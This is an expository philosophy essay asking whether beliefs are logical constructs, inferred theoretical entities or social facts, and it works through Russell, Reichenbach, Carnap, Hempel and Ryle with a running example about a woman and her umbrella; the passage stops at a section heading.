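# What Beliefs Are: Logical Constructs, Theoretical Entities or Social Reality

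## What is being asked when we ask what a belief is

A belief, as philosophers use the word, is the state of taking something to be true. Most beliefs are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) includes as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Nobody disputes that people talk about one another's beliefs, or that such talk is useful. Philosophers disagree about whether it describes a pattern in what a person does, an inner state that produces what she does, or a standing she has among other people.

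When we ask what a belief is, we are asking what believing something consists in. Suppose Ana hears a forecast of rain on Tuesday evening and goes to bed. On Wednesday morning, while thinking about the bus timetable, she takes an umbrella and leaves the house. If her brother, who plans to play tennis that afternoon, asked her about the weather, she would tease him by saying she expects sunshine. Ana believed that it would rain while she slept and while she thought about the bus, and she would still believe it while telling her brother otherwise.

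### Beliefs, attitudes and ascriptions

Most contemporary philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance that someone has towards a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, so "snow is white" and its German translation express the same proposition. Reports of propositional attitudes usually name a person, an attitude and a proposition, as in "Ana believes that it will rain", "the farmer hopes that it will rain" and "her brother fears that it will rain".

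Philosophers commonly sort these attitudes by direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* puts believing, suspecting and expecting on one side, and desiring, wishing and hoping on the other. A belief ought to match the world. If Wednesday stays dry, Ana has made a mistake, but the farmer is only disappointed.

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*, their entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that the English phrase "I believe that" often signals either a strong, faith-like conviction or some doubt. The philosophical use of "believe" implies neither conviction nor doubt.

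To ascribe a mental state to someone is to say or think that they have it. When Ana's brother notices the missing umbrella and thinks "she believes it will rain", he ascribes a belief to her. When she tells him she expects sunshine, she falsely ascribes one to herself. The belief is a condition of Ana and the ascription is something her brother does, but philosophers disagree about whether she could have the belief if nobody could ever ascribe it to her.

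Ascriptions of this kind make up most of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining, predicting and judging people by their beliefs and desires. Ana's brother explains her umbrella by saying that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. He might also predict that she will bring in the washing, or think her foolish for trusting the forecast. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe beliefs as "fundamental posits" of folk psychology, but calling them posits already favours one of the rival accounts, so it is safer to begin from the practice.

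Philosophers of mind also argue about pains, but the dispute is more serious for beliefs, as the example of the sleeping Ana shows. A pain is something a person feels. The philosopher Hilary Putnam observed that a man can have severe polio without knowing it but cannot have severe pain without knowing it, because any situation he cannot tell apart from being in pain counts as being in pain. Whatever theory of pain one prefers, there is an experience for it to be about.

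A standing belief need not come with any experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with an occurrent belief, which is at the front of the mind. It compares a standing belief to the fact that Corina runs a six-minute mile, which is true even when she is asleep. Ana may have no thought of rain at three in the morning. If she still believes then that it will rain, something other than a passing experience must make it true that she believes it.

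Unlike pains, beliefs also multiply. Someone who knows that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it is hard to imagine a head with a separate item in it for each belief. However, according to the encyclopedia article *Propositional Attitudes*, it is unclear whether states with content, such as beliefs, and states of the other kind, such as pains, are mutually exclusive. Fear of a dog in a doorway, for example, seems to be both felt and about something.

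### A taxpayer, a virus and a banknote

One answer is that a belief is a logical construct, which means that all talk of it can in principle be replaced by talk of other, more basic things. On this view, to say that Ana believes it will rain is to sum up many facts about what she does and would do. The average taxpayer is a construct of the same kind. If a ministry announces that the average taxpayer paid 9,000 euros last year, the announcement may be true and useful for planning, but nobody will ever meet this taxpayer, because the sentence only restates facts about actual people, namely the total they paid divided by their number. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, used the average taxpayer to explain what he called a category-mistake, the error of assigning something to the wrong logical type. John Doe can be a relative, a friend, an enemy or a stranger to Richard Roe, but not to the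 Average Taxpayer, and if he keeps thinking of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will end up imagining "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere". Someone who knew everything that Ana does and would do, and still asked where her belief was, would on this view be making the same mistake.

Others take the belief to be an inner state that we infer from what Ana does, much as doctors infer a virus from symptoms. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, described how researchers discovered that a virus caused polio. Doctors then said that certain patients who had shown every symptom but had not carried the virus had never had polio. On Putnam's reading, "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, whatever it turned out to be, so the doctors had not changed the word's meaning. He concluded that causes are not logical constructions out of their effects,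 so no description of symptoms, however long, amounts to a statement about the virus. Putnam was writing about pain, but the reasoning also applies to belief if beliefs are causes. The umbrella is then evidence for a further state, which could have been absent even if the evidence were the same. Philosophers call such a state a theoretical entity, and Hans Reichenbach introduced terms for the contrast between constructs and inferred entities.

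The remaining answer is that having a belief depends on how people treat one another. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, says that a twenty-euro note has a "status function", which it can perform only because people collectively accept it as having a certain status. Nothing a chemist could find in the note distinguishes it as valid money. Similarly, Smit and Buekens (2023) say that a president holds office by being recognised as president, not through any physical property. They cite Searle's formula for such facts, "X counts as Y in C"; for example, this piece of paper counts as twenty euros in the eurozone. On this view, among people who treat one another as believers and hold one another to the consequences, someone like Ana who has heard the forecast and taken the umbrella counts as believing that it will rain. Her brother, for example, is entitled to reproach her when he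 comes home soaked.

Searle's examples, however, are money, presidents and professorships, and the step from these to belief is considerable. Accepting a note as money seems to consist of having attitudes towards it. Anyone who explains belief by acceptance therefore needs an account of acceptance that does not already assume belief.

The practical success of folk psychology does not show whether beliefs are logical constructs, theoretical entities or social reality, because all three can support successful predictions. A planner can predict the demand for nursery places from the size of the average family, a doctor can predict the course of an illness from the virus causing it, and a shopkeeper can predict from a glance at a banknote whether the bank will accept it.

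### Two ways of being a realist

"Are beliefs real?" runs together a question about talk and a question about what there is.

The question about talk is whether ascriptions state facts, or at least aim to. A realist about folk psychology, in this sense, says that they do, but need not hold that any ascription is true. People who accused a neighbour of witchcraft meant to state a fact about her, although they were always wrong. Someone who says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street is not trying to state a fact about a real person, so a census of Victorian London would not show that he was wrong.

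The question about what there is concerns whether beliefs exist, whatever purpose we have in ascribing them. Someone who says they do is a realist about mental entities. Realism by itself leaves open what beliefs are like, and it allows that research may one day describe them in terms that Ana's brother would not recognise.

A philosopher can hold either view without the other. Eliminativists agree that belief talk is meant to state facts, but deny that there are any beliefs. Mandelbaum and Ballarini compare this case to those of witches and phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning released. Another philosopher might hold that there are inner states for scientific psychology to discover, but that everyday ascriptions serve a different purpose, such as making conduct intelligible and open to praise or blame. Folk psychology and laboratory psychology would then not be competitors,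 because only laboratory psychology would be meant to describe the mind.

Even a true belief ascription would not settle whether a belief is a thing that someone has. "The average American has 2.3 children" can be true although no American has 2.3 children. Kennedy and Stanley's *On 'Average'* (2009) describes how much philosophers and linguists have based on such sentences. Noam Chomsky and Norbert Hornstein used them as evidence against the idea that meaning rests on a relation between words and objects in the world. Joseph Melia and Stephen Yablo used them to argue that speakers can use a phrase that seems to refer to a thing without committing themselves to its existence. If Melia and Yablo are right, "Ana has a belief about the weather" could be true even if there is no such thing as a belief that Ana has.

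Ryle argued that "exist" has different senses when applied to minds and to bodies. He thought that saying both exist was as poor a joke as saying that three things are now rising: the tide, hopes and the average age of death. He was not denying that people have minds. But if he was right, answering yes to "are there beliefs?" tells us little until we know which sense of "exist" is meant. Realists often add that what is real must exist independently of what anyone thinks about it. Viruses meet this condition, but money does not, and it would be strange to call money unreal when people can lose it.

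None of this is settled. In their introduction to *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue of the Polish philosophy journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski describe a revival of the debate in recent years. Krzysztof Posłajko's claim that beliefs exist but are not real prompted the discussion in that issue.

### Four questions for every account

Theories of belief differ in vocabulary as much as in substance, so it helps to ask the same questions of each. The answers are fairly clear for taxpayers, viruses and banknotes, but not in Ana's case.

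1. What makes an ascription true? The ministry's announcement is true because of what actual people paid, and a diagnosis of polio is true because of a virus. A note is good because the right bank issued it and people accept what that bank issues. An account of belief has to name whatever plays this part for "Ana believes that it will rain". It has to be something that is there while she sleeps, and that survives her telling her brother the opposite.

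2. Could two beings who behave alike differ in belief? "Alike" here covers what they would do as well as what they in fact do. Two countries whose taxpayers all pay the same sums cannot differ in their averages. Two patients with the same symptoms can differ in whether they carry the virus, and of two sheets of paper that match to the last fibre one may be a forgery. With people, intuition pulls both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, before anyone has looked inside his head. But it also seems to make sense to say that Jones was exhibiting all the symptoms of anger and may not really have been angry. That sentence opens *Psychological Concepts, Explication,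 and Ordinary Language*, an attack on philosophers who held that it makes no sense.

3. Does the belief cause the behaviour? Viruses damage tissue, while the average taxpayer has never paid for a bridge. Ana took the umbrella because she believed that it would rain, but "because" may introduce a cause, or a reason that justifies what she did, or a pattern into which it fits. Posłajko holds that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes. Annemarie Kalis, writing in the same Studia Semiotyczne issue, objects that someone who says "Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her health" is not doing metaphysics. Experimenters, for their part, treat belief as something they can vary. In one design that Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe, researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, and then tell half of each group that they are getting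 nicotine and the other half that they are not. Gu and colleagues reported in 2015 that believing one was getting nicotine did more for cravings, and for one kind of learning from reward, than nicotine itself. That is good evidence that what people take to be true makes a difference to them. It does not yet tell us whether the difference comes from a separate inner item or from a broader change in how the smoker is disposed to react.

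4. Could everyone be wrong about it? Everyone could have the average tax bill wrong, if enough people hid their income. Everyone was ignorant of the polio virus until somebody found it. Money is less simple. A forged note might fool every person who ever handles it, but people could hardly all be mistaken in treating euro notes in general as money, because their treating them so is a large part of what makes them money. When people stop believing in the value of money, as Leezenberg (2011) remarks, the consequences are serious and real, hyperinflation among them. So suppose that Ana, her brother and everyone else who ever observes her agree that she believes it will rain. Could they all be mistaken? And could the whole of humanity be mistaken, as the eliminativist thinks, in supposing that anybody has ever believed anything?

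## Construction or inference: two ways to treat the unobserved, 1914 to 1956

We can treat something nobody observes as a construction, like the average taxpayer, or as something we infer, as doctors infer a virus. Philosophers first faced this choice over numbers, tables and atoms. Between 1914 and 1956, a few philosophers and some psychologists who studied rats extended it to states of mind. Much of the vocabulary people now use to argue about belief comes from that period.

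### Russell's maxim

Physicists claim to rest their science on observation, but molecules have no colour and atoms make no noise. What we observe are patches of colour and noises, which Bertrand Russell called sense-data. To check a claim about atoms against sense-data, we need to know that the two are correlated. We normally learn that two things are correlated by observing them together, but here we observe only the sense-data. In *The Relation of Sense-Data to Physics*, Russell (1914) proposed to avoid this problem by defining the objects of physics in terms of sense-data. His maxim was "Wherever possible, logical constructions are to be substituted for inferred entities."

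Russell took the method from mathematics. Three cups and three spoons seem to have their number in common. We could infer that the number three exists as an entity, but its existence would remain open to doubt. Russell instead defined the number of a collection as the class of all collections with equally many members. Two collections have equally many members if we can pair their members off with none left over. The class of all three-member collections has every property that arithmetic requires of the number three. In general, we take the sentences that seem to mention a doubtful entity, work out what properties it would need for those sentences to be true, and build something with those properties out of less doubtful materials. We can then interpret the sentences as being about what we have built.

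Russell treated a table in the same way. It looks brown to one man, but white and shiny to another, towards whom it reflects the light. People ordinarily infer a single thing behind these appearances. Russell identified the table with the whole class of its appearances, including those it would present from places where nobody is standing. He did not deny that something might underlie them, but he thought it better not to assert this because he did not need it.

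Russell hoped that construction would make knowledge of objects secure. If a table is a class of appearances, nobody who grants the appearances can doubt the table, and we can check claims about it against experience. However, he could not carry the programme through. A complete construction would have used only one person's sense-data, and Russell admitted that he still had to infer other people's sense-data from their testimony and by analogy with his own mind. He joked that most readers, in whom human affection was stronger than the desire for logical economy, would not mind. In *My Philosophical Development*, he later attributed the hope of building everything unperceived out of what one perceives to his "first enthusiasm".

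Russell therefore continued to infer some things, including other people's experiences. Applying his maxim to Ana's belief means going further than he did and identifying the belief with what she does and would do, such as taking an umbrella, bringing in the washing and giving certain answers. Whether that is possible depends on whether sentences about the belief are equivalent to sentences about her conduct.

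### The wall and its bricks

Hans Reichenbach, who led a circle of philosophers and scientists in Berlin, gave a test for this in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He distinguished two ways in which sentences about one thing can be tied to sentences about others, reduction and projection, and explained both in the second chapter, *Impressions and the External World*.

In a reduction the tie is equivalence. "The state is waging war" means the same as a long list of sentences about soldiers shooting, people working in armament factories and others writing in offices. Often several different lists would do. Good weather may consist of a clear sky and still air, or of some cloud and a fresh wind. Reichenbach therefore allowed alternatives in the formula:

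a ≡ (c₁ and c₂ and …) or (d₁ and d₂ and …) or …

Here *a* is the sentence about the abstract thing, and each bracket holds one set of concrete facts that would make *a* true. The sentence *a* is true if and only if at least one bracket is true, and the right-hand side gives its whole meaning. Reichenbach called such abstract things abstracta, and the ordinary observable things they are built from concreta.

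Reichenbach's model was a brick wall. Any statement about the wall can be replaced by one about the bricks and their arrangement. The wall can't survive the destruction of its bricks, but the bricks can survive if the wall is pulled down and they are scattered. One objection is that an architect could replace the bricks one at a time and leave the wall standing. Reichenbach answered that such a wall is defined by alternatives, as one set of bricks or another, just as good weather is defined by alternative conditions.

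Reichenbach thought that whether abstracta exist is for us to decide. We say that a family's furniture or a regiment exists, but not the height of a mountain or left-handedness, and we hesitate over the state. A merchant may speak of supply and demand as real things where an electrician would not. They do not disagree about any fact, because each could restate everything they mean in terms of concreta. Reichenbach suspected that we grant existence to whatever we often deal with and have a noun for. But we may not count an abstractum alongside its elements, so furniture consisting of a table, three chairs and a cupboard is five things, not six.

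If beliefs are abstracta, someone who says "there are no beliefs, only people disposed to act in certain ways" and someone who says "there are beliefs, and they consist of such dispositions" differ only in how they use "there are".

### The birds and their shadows

Reichenbach illustrated projection with birds. Sunlight from above throws a bird's shadow on the ground, and a second, horizontal beam throws another on an upright screen. From the two shadows we can work out where the bird is, so we can match every sentence about the bird's movements with a sentence about the shadows. This differs from the wall example because each sentence makes the other probable but does not guarantee it. A fault in the screen might remove a shadow while the bird flies on, and something other than a bird might cast the same shadow. The bird and the shadows can also exist without each other. In the book's fourth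 chapter, *The Projective Construction of the World on the Concreta Basis*, Reichenbach called things that we can only infer in this way illata, from the Latin for "inferred". His examples include atoms, radio waves and electricity.

To answer the obvious objection that we know birds are not shadows because we have seen birds, Reichenbach imagined people who live inside a huge cube with walls of white cloth. Birds fly outside. The sun casts their shadows on the ceiling, and mirrors cast a second set on one of the side walls. Nobody can approach the walls or leave. A Copernicus among them turns a telescope on the dark spots and finds that they come in pairs. When a spot on the ceiling loses its tail in a fight, so does a spot on the wall at the same moment. He concludes that each pair has a single cause outside the cube.

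The positivists of the cube hold that a statement means no more than what observation could settle, and they reply that Copernicus has found a new way of describing pairs of spots. No possible observation inside the cube would show his birds to be real or unreal, so "there are birds" means the same as "the spots are paired". Reichenbach agreed that no observation would settle the matter with certainty, but he held that this is true of every matter, since even a table might turn out to be an image in a concave mirror. Observations make a sentence more or less probable, and he called this probability its weight. It is very improbable that so many tails would vanish together by chance, but it is to be expected if there are birds. Two hypotheses that receive different weights from the same observations differ in meaning, so "there are birds" has a surplus meaning over any description of the spots.

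A positivist can improve the reply by replacing chance with a law by which a change in one spot directly produces a change in its partner. Both sides then make the same predictions about the spots. Reichenbach's physicist still prefers the explanation that birds cast them, because whenever he has seen paired shadows before, a third body cast them.

The physicist's inference depends heavily on his having seen bodies and their shadows together in his own world, a pattern he extends to a new case. It is less clear that anyone can do this with beliefs. Nobody has observed people taking umbrellas, separately identified a belief in each of them, and then extended the pattern to Ana. Our own case doesn't supply the pattern either, if Reichenbach was right to deny that we observe our mental states by looking inward. On his account, a man who says he has a certain visual impression observes a thing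 in front of him and infers the inner process.

### Where Reichenbach's scheme puts beliefs

Reichenbach discussed behaviourism, the school of psychology that confined itself to what observers can record from outside. Some of its followers equated mental states with behaviour. Suppose a man raises his voice, springs from his chair, leaves and slams the door. On their view, to call him angry is just to report these reactions. Reichenbach objected that the reactions only make his anger probable. If we knew his inner state exactly, including every process in his nervous system, we would know whether he was angry. The anger is thus a projection from the reactions, but it is also reducible to what goes on inside the man.

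Atoms involve a similar combination. Physicists inferred them, with probability only, from the behaviour of visible bodies, and visible bodies turned out to be made of them. Reichenbach called this internal projection. A wall reduces to bricks by definition, because we start with the bricks and say what counts as a wall. With atoms we start from the finished body, and its reduction to atoms is an empirical result that might have been false.

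The fourth chapter deals with anger, love, joy and hunger. Jeanne Peijnenburg's *Are There Mental Entities?* (1999) works out what the scheme implies for beliefs. On her reading of Reichenbach, sensations are illata, inferred from observable events in and around the body. The states of everyday psychology, including beliefs and desires, are abstracta of an unusual kind, because they are built of illata as well as concreta. Ana's belief would then be a pattern made up partly of things like the umbrella and partly of inner processes that her brother can only infer. Peijnenburg concludes that beliefs and desires are examples of internal projection. She criticises Daniel Dennett, who later borrowed the terms "illata" and "abstracta" from Reichenbach, for wanting to split a mixed thing in two.

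The label does not fit perfectly. Reichenbach introduced the term "internal projection" for inference from a thing to its own parts, and in psychology he mentioned it in connection with bodily feelings. He wrote that the "higher" states are abstracta built up of concreta and illata, which describes what they consist of, not how we know them. Still, both descriptions can be true of the same state. Ana's brother may infer inner processes from her conduct, and then count those processes, together with the conduct, as her believing that it will rain.

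Peijnenburg adds that states may differ in how much of each they contain. She expects politeness to remain a mere summary of how someone responds, but thinks researchers might one day trace aggressiveness to a chemical substance. She offers this as a guess about future science, but it illustrates that, on this scheme, we cannot tell from the word "belief" alone whether a belief is a construct, like the wall, or an inferred entity, like the bird.

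### Reduction sentences and the untested case

Even those who wanted to construct mental states out of conduct needed a way to write the construction down, and the obvious way fails. Let T(x) mean that x is leaving the house with an umbrella to hand, U(x) that x takes the umbrella, and B(x) that x believes it will rain. One might try:

B(x) ↔ (T(x) → U(x))

In words, x believes that it will rain if and only if this conditional is true: if x is leaving the house and an umbrella is to hand, x takes it. The inner arrow causes a problem because in standard logic a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Ana, asleep at three in the morning, is not leaving the house, so the conditional is true of her and she counts as believing that it will rain. So do all her sleeping neighbours. If we define the belief that it will stay dry in the same way, by leaving the umbrella behind, they all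 count as believing that too.

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of logical positivists, dealt with this in *Testability and Meaning*, published in two parts in 1936 and 1937. His own example was solubility. A match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water would count as soluble, if "soluble" meant "dissolves if put in water" with that arrow for "if". Carnap gave up explicit definition for such words and used what he called reduction sentences. The simplest form moves the test condition to the front:

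T(x) → (B(x) ↔ U(x))

If x is leaving the house with an umbrella within reach, then x believes that it will rain if and only if x takes the umbrella. This sentence determines who has the belief only among people in that situation. It no longer follows that the sleepers have the belief, but it doesn't follow that Ana has it either. We have given "believes that it will rain" a meaning only in some circumstances.

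We can fill part of the gap with further tests. Let A(x) mean that someone asks x about the weather, and S(x) that x answers that it will rain:

A(x) → (B(x) ↔ S(x))

Each sentence taken alone looks like a decision about how to use a word. Together they imply that anyone in both situations takes the umbrella if and only if they say it will rain. This claim does not contain the word "believes", and it is empirical, so it might be false. Carnap saw that sets of reduction sentences could have factual content of this kind. In Ana's case the claim is false once her brother asks. She takes the umbrella, so by one sentence she believes that it will rain, but she tells him to expect sunshine, so by the other she does not.

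We must either drop one of the two sentences or weaken both. We might say that taking an umbrella and saying that it will rain are each usually a sign of the belief. But then neither act settles whether Ana has it, and the belief begins to look more like something we infer from her acts than something we construct out of them.

### Habit strength in rats

Psychologists of learning faced the same choice. Clark Hull hoped to derive the behaviour of rats and people from a small set of laws, and his theory used many quantities that nobody could observe. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) complained that Hull treated "symbolic constructs, intervening variables, or hypothetical entities" as roughly the same thing, and proposed distinguishing intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. An intervening variable is a way of grouping observed quantities. Its definition uses only terms from the empirical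 laws it summarises, we can calculate its value directly from those laws, and statements about it are correct if and only if the laws hold. A hypothetical construct is a supposed process or entity that nobody has observed, and claims about it go beyond the empirical laws.

Suppose that a rat receives food for pressing a lever, and that we define its habit strength after N rewarded presses as H = 1 − 0.9ᴺ, a simplified version of the sort of learning curve Hull used. After ten rewards H is about 0.65, and after twenty about 0.88. If we use H only to predict how long the rat will go on pressing once the food stops, H is an intervening variable. We could not then be wrong about the rat's habit strength if the laws connecting rewards with pressing were correct. If we add that H measures a change in the connections between the rat's nerve cells, it becomes a hypothetical construct. A physiologist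 might look for that change and not find it, even if every prediction about the lever had come true.

The word "construct" can mislead here, because a hypothetical construct is an inferred entity, which is what Russell wanted to replace with a construction. *Constructions and inferred entities* traces the confusion to a shift in usage after Russell, when many writers, including the physicist and philosopher Henry Margenau, came to call the inferred entity itself a "construct".

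Psychological testing raised the same issue in practice. According to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), testers must investigate what they called construct validity whenever no criterion is accepted as fully defining the quality they want to measure. If believing that it will rain were an intervening variable, a list of acts and answers could define it completely, leaving no question whether the list measured the right thing.

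### Ana's umbrella in numbers

By 1956 Carnap accepted both sorts of concept. In *The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts* he distinguished pure dispositions from theoretical terms. Peijnenburg compares these to Reichenbach's abstracta and illata, respectively. To have a pure disposition is just to respond in a certain observable way to a certain observable stimulus. A theoretical term gets its meaning from a theory's postulates and from rules that link some of the theory's terms to observations. A test result for a theoretical term counts, in Carnap's words, "only as probabilistic evidence, hence at best as a reliable indicator". He left scientists some freedom to choose how to treat a given concept, guided by what proved useful.

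We can put numbers on the umbrella as an indicator. Before Wednesday morning, let the probability that Ana believes it will rain be 0.5. Say that she takes an umbrella with probability 0.8 if she believes it, and 0.1 if she does not. Her brother then sees that the umbrella has gone:

P(B | U) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

In a hundred such cases, fifty people believe that it will rain, and forty of them take umbrellas. Five of the other fifty also take umbrellas, so forty of the forty-five people with umbrellas have the belief. If the umbrella had still been in its stand, the probability of the belief would have fallen to about 0.18 rather than zero, because some people who expect rain forget their umbrellas.

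If the belief is an illatum, 0.89 is the probability that a particular state is present in Ana on Wednesday morning, just as a virus might be present in a patient. The figure of 0.8 is then how often that state leads to taking an umbrella. More evidence about her conduct can bring the probability closer to 1, but the evidence is never the state itself, and even someone who knew everything she does and would do could be wrong about whether she has the belief.

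If the belief is an abstractum made up entirely of conduct and dispositions to act, her brother has seen one part of the pattern and is guessing the rest. The 0.89 is then the probability that she has the rest of the pattern, for example that she would bring in the washing or advise the farmer to wait. The 0.8 is the proportion of people with that pattern who take an umbrella on a given morning. Someone who knew the whole pattern could be uncertain whether she has the belief only where the word "belief" is vague.

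We can ascribe beliefs only with probability, but this does not show that they are inner states, because the arithmetic is the same on both readings. Reichenbach saw a version of this problem for physical objects. A positivist could grant that a few impressions only make a table probable, and then claim that "there is a table" is equivalent to a much larger set of impressions, including future ones. Reichenbach replied, as Putnam later did about polio, that no collection of effects amounts to their cause, and he applied this even to infinite collections. The reply is good if the thing in question is a cause, but the two readings disagree about whether Ana's belief is a cause of her taking the umbrella or a pattern to which her taking it belongs.

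On the mixed account that Peijnenburg finds in Reichenbach, the 0.89 covers both the conduct Ana's brother has not seen and the inner processes he cannot see. We could choose whether to say that the resulting whole "exists", but not whether those processes are going on in Ana. A physiologist would have to find that out, and Reichenbach conceded that physiologists could not yet tell inner states apart as finely as an observer of stimuli and reactions could.

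## Belief as a disposition to behave, 1932 to 1963

Before he turned to reduction sentences, Carnap claimed in *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932) that every psychological sentence can be translated into a sentence about the physical state of a body. He relied on verificationism, the theory of meaning held by the positivists in Reichenbach's cube. On this theory, we test a sentence by deducing from it reports of what we should observe and comparing them with what we do observe. Two sentences that yield the same reports have the same meaning, and a sentence that yields none is meaningless.

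Carnap compared "Mr A is now excited" with "this wooden support is very firm". To call the support firm is to say that it has a structure that does not visibly bend under a slight load. To call Mr A excited is to say that his body, and especially his nervous system, has a certain structure. The signs of this structure are a fast pulse, rapid breathing, and a disposition to answer questions vehemently and badly and to move agitatedly when stimulated.

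This seems to leave out what Mr A feels. Carnap replied with the case of a man who tells us that he was angry yesterday. Without its implications about his body, Carnap argued, nobody else could test the statement, so it would be meaningless to them, and the man's saying it could not give it a meaning. Carnap thought we should treat such reports as evidence about the man's body, much as we treat a barometer reading as evidence about the weather. His reply works only for people who already accept that an untestable sentence has no meaning.

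Another logical positivist, Carl Hempel, applied the method to "Paul has a toothache" in 1935, in a passage Stephen Stich quotes in *The Theory-Theory*. Hempel held that the sentence merely abbreviates all sentences like these: Paul weeps and makes certain gestures. He says "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is wrong. A closer look reveals a decayed tooth. His blood pressure, digestion and reaction times show certain changes. Certain processes occur in his central nervous system.

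### Ana's belief as a list of tests

A translation of "Ana believes that it will rain" might begin like this:

1. If Ana is leaving the house and an umbrella is to hand, she takes it.
2. If someone asks her about the weather, she says that it will rain.
3. If there is washing on the line, she brings it in.
4. If someone offers her an even bet that the day will be dry, she refuses it.
5. Such and such processes occur in her central nervous system.

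The list has no end, partly for a harmless reason. Carnap pointed out in *Testability and Meaning* that we can derive infinitely many predictions even from "There is a white sheet of paper on this table". We can never finish testing that sentence, so we stop when we are sure enough for practical purposes.

We keep having to add new kinds of item to Ana's list. She would also cover her bicycle, put off painting the fence and be surprised by a blue sky. We have to add exceptions to the existing items too. She takes the umbrella unless her coat has a hood, or she is going by car, or her hands are full. An infinite list would be acceptable if we had a rule for continuing it. "This number is even" implies that the number is not 1, not 3, not 5 and so on, and anyone can continue that list. The obvious rule for Ana's list is to add whatever else it would make sense to do if one believed that it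 would rain, but this rule contains "believed that it would rain", the words we wanted to replace.

Carnap also tried a much shorter analysis, which Stich discusses. On this analysis, John believes that snow is white if he is disposed to respond affirmatively to "Snow is white" or to some logically equivalent sentence. This replaces the list with a single disposition, but it gives the wrong result when Ana tells her brother to expect sunshine. Stich adds that John might keep quiet about snow because he thinks an honest answer would make his questioner violent.

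In *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory*, Crawford argues against the usual textbook reading of Carnap and Hempel, on which they held a theory about what mental words mean that a philosopher could check by reflection alone. Nobody could learn by reflecting on the word "toothache" that toothaches affect digestion, so Hempel cannot have meant the item about digestion as a definition in the usual sense. Carnap explicitly allowed translations that depend on laws of nature. In a letter of 1933 he offered two translations of "N. has a visual image of a house". He took the first, that N.'s organism is in the state of house-imagining, to be equivalent to the original by logic alone. The equivalence of the second, which described an electrochemical condition of N.'s organism, also depended on natural laws.

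If Crawford is right, the fifth item on Ana's list is the important one. Carnap expected definitions by disposition to be temporary. Physicists had first defined temperature by what happens to mercury in a thermometer, and later by the average kinetic energy of molecules. He hoped that physiologists would do something similar for excitement. A physiologist who found the condition that goes with expecting rain could then remove the umbrella and the washing from the translation and keep them as evidence. This makes Carnap's programme more plausible but much less behaviourist.

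### The visitor who asks for the university

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle attacked a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes and called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". On this picture, everyone lives two lives at once, a public one in which their body does things and a private one that only they can observe. Ryle objected that if this were true, nobody could ever be confident that another person was clever, vain or credulous. Yet teachers, magistrates and novelists make such judgements every day, and they know how to correct their mistakes.

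Ryle thought the picture rested on a category-mistake, the same error that makes John Doe look for the Average Taxpayer among his fellow citizens. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and asks where the university is. He supposes the university is another institution of the same sort, when it is the way everything he has seen is organised. In another example, a foreigner watching cricket wonders which player is responsible for the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players bowl, bat and field, and a man who bowls keenly is not doing two things.

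Ana's belief would be related to her conduct as the university is related to its colleges. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the visitor can see the colleges at any time of day, while Ana does nothing about the rain when she is asleep. Ryle used dispositions to account for what is true of her then.

### Thin ice

Glass can be brittle without ever breaking. To call it brittle is to say that it would shatter if something struck it. Ryle called brittleness a single-track disposition because it shows itself in only one way. Hardness has indefinitely many manifestations. For example, a hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts us if we bump into it and makes a ball bounce.

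Ryle treated belief as a disposition that, like hardness, shows itself in many different ways. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tends to say so, agree when others say it and draw conclusions from it, but also to skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn other skaters. Ryle rejected the assumption, often made by philosophers who recognized "believe" as a dispositional word, that the disposition must show itself in one special inner act, such as silently affirming "the ice is thin". He compared this to inferring that solicitors, because we see them only drafting wills and defending clients, must do their real "solicitoring" behind locked doors.

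This helps with a case that reduction sentences left unsolved, in which Ana's umbrella indicates one belief and her answer to her brother another. Ryle describes a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will bear, but plainly has his doubts, because he stays near the edge, calls his children away from the middle and watches the life-belts. What a person says is one part of the pattern, and the rest can outweigh it. On this account Ana believes that it will rain, because only her remark to her brother does not fit that belief.

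Ryle also held that ascribing a disposition to someone licenses inferences about them. He compared a law of nature to a season ticket, because it entitles us to move from one factual statement to another. "John Doe knows French" is a ticket of this kind for a particular man. If we know that he has just read a telegram in French, it entitles us to conclude that he understood it. We do not withdraw the statement if he fails to respond when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic. In the same way, "Ana believes that it will rain" entitles her brother to expect that the washing will be in, and to explain why the umbrella has gone.

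For Ryle, "she took the umbrella because she believed that it would rain" is like "the glass broke because it was brittle". Neither explanation names an event that triggered what happened, as "the glass broke because a stone hit it" does. Both are still informative, because the stone might have been heavy enough to break anything, and Ana might have taken the umbrella to return it to a neighbour.

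Ryle went further and denied that dispositional statements report any state of affairs, visible or hidden. He argued that people who insist on a hidden state infer it only from the success of our predictions, and that it would serve only to justify predictions we already know we may make. This is a fair objection to a state with no other use, but not a good argument against looking for a hidden state, since finding one may let us make new predictions. For example, a physicist who knows how the molecules in glass hold together can predict how a new kind of glass will behave before anyone has tested it.

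### Why Ryle was not a reductive behaviourist

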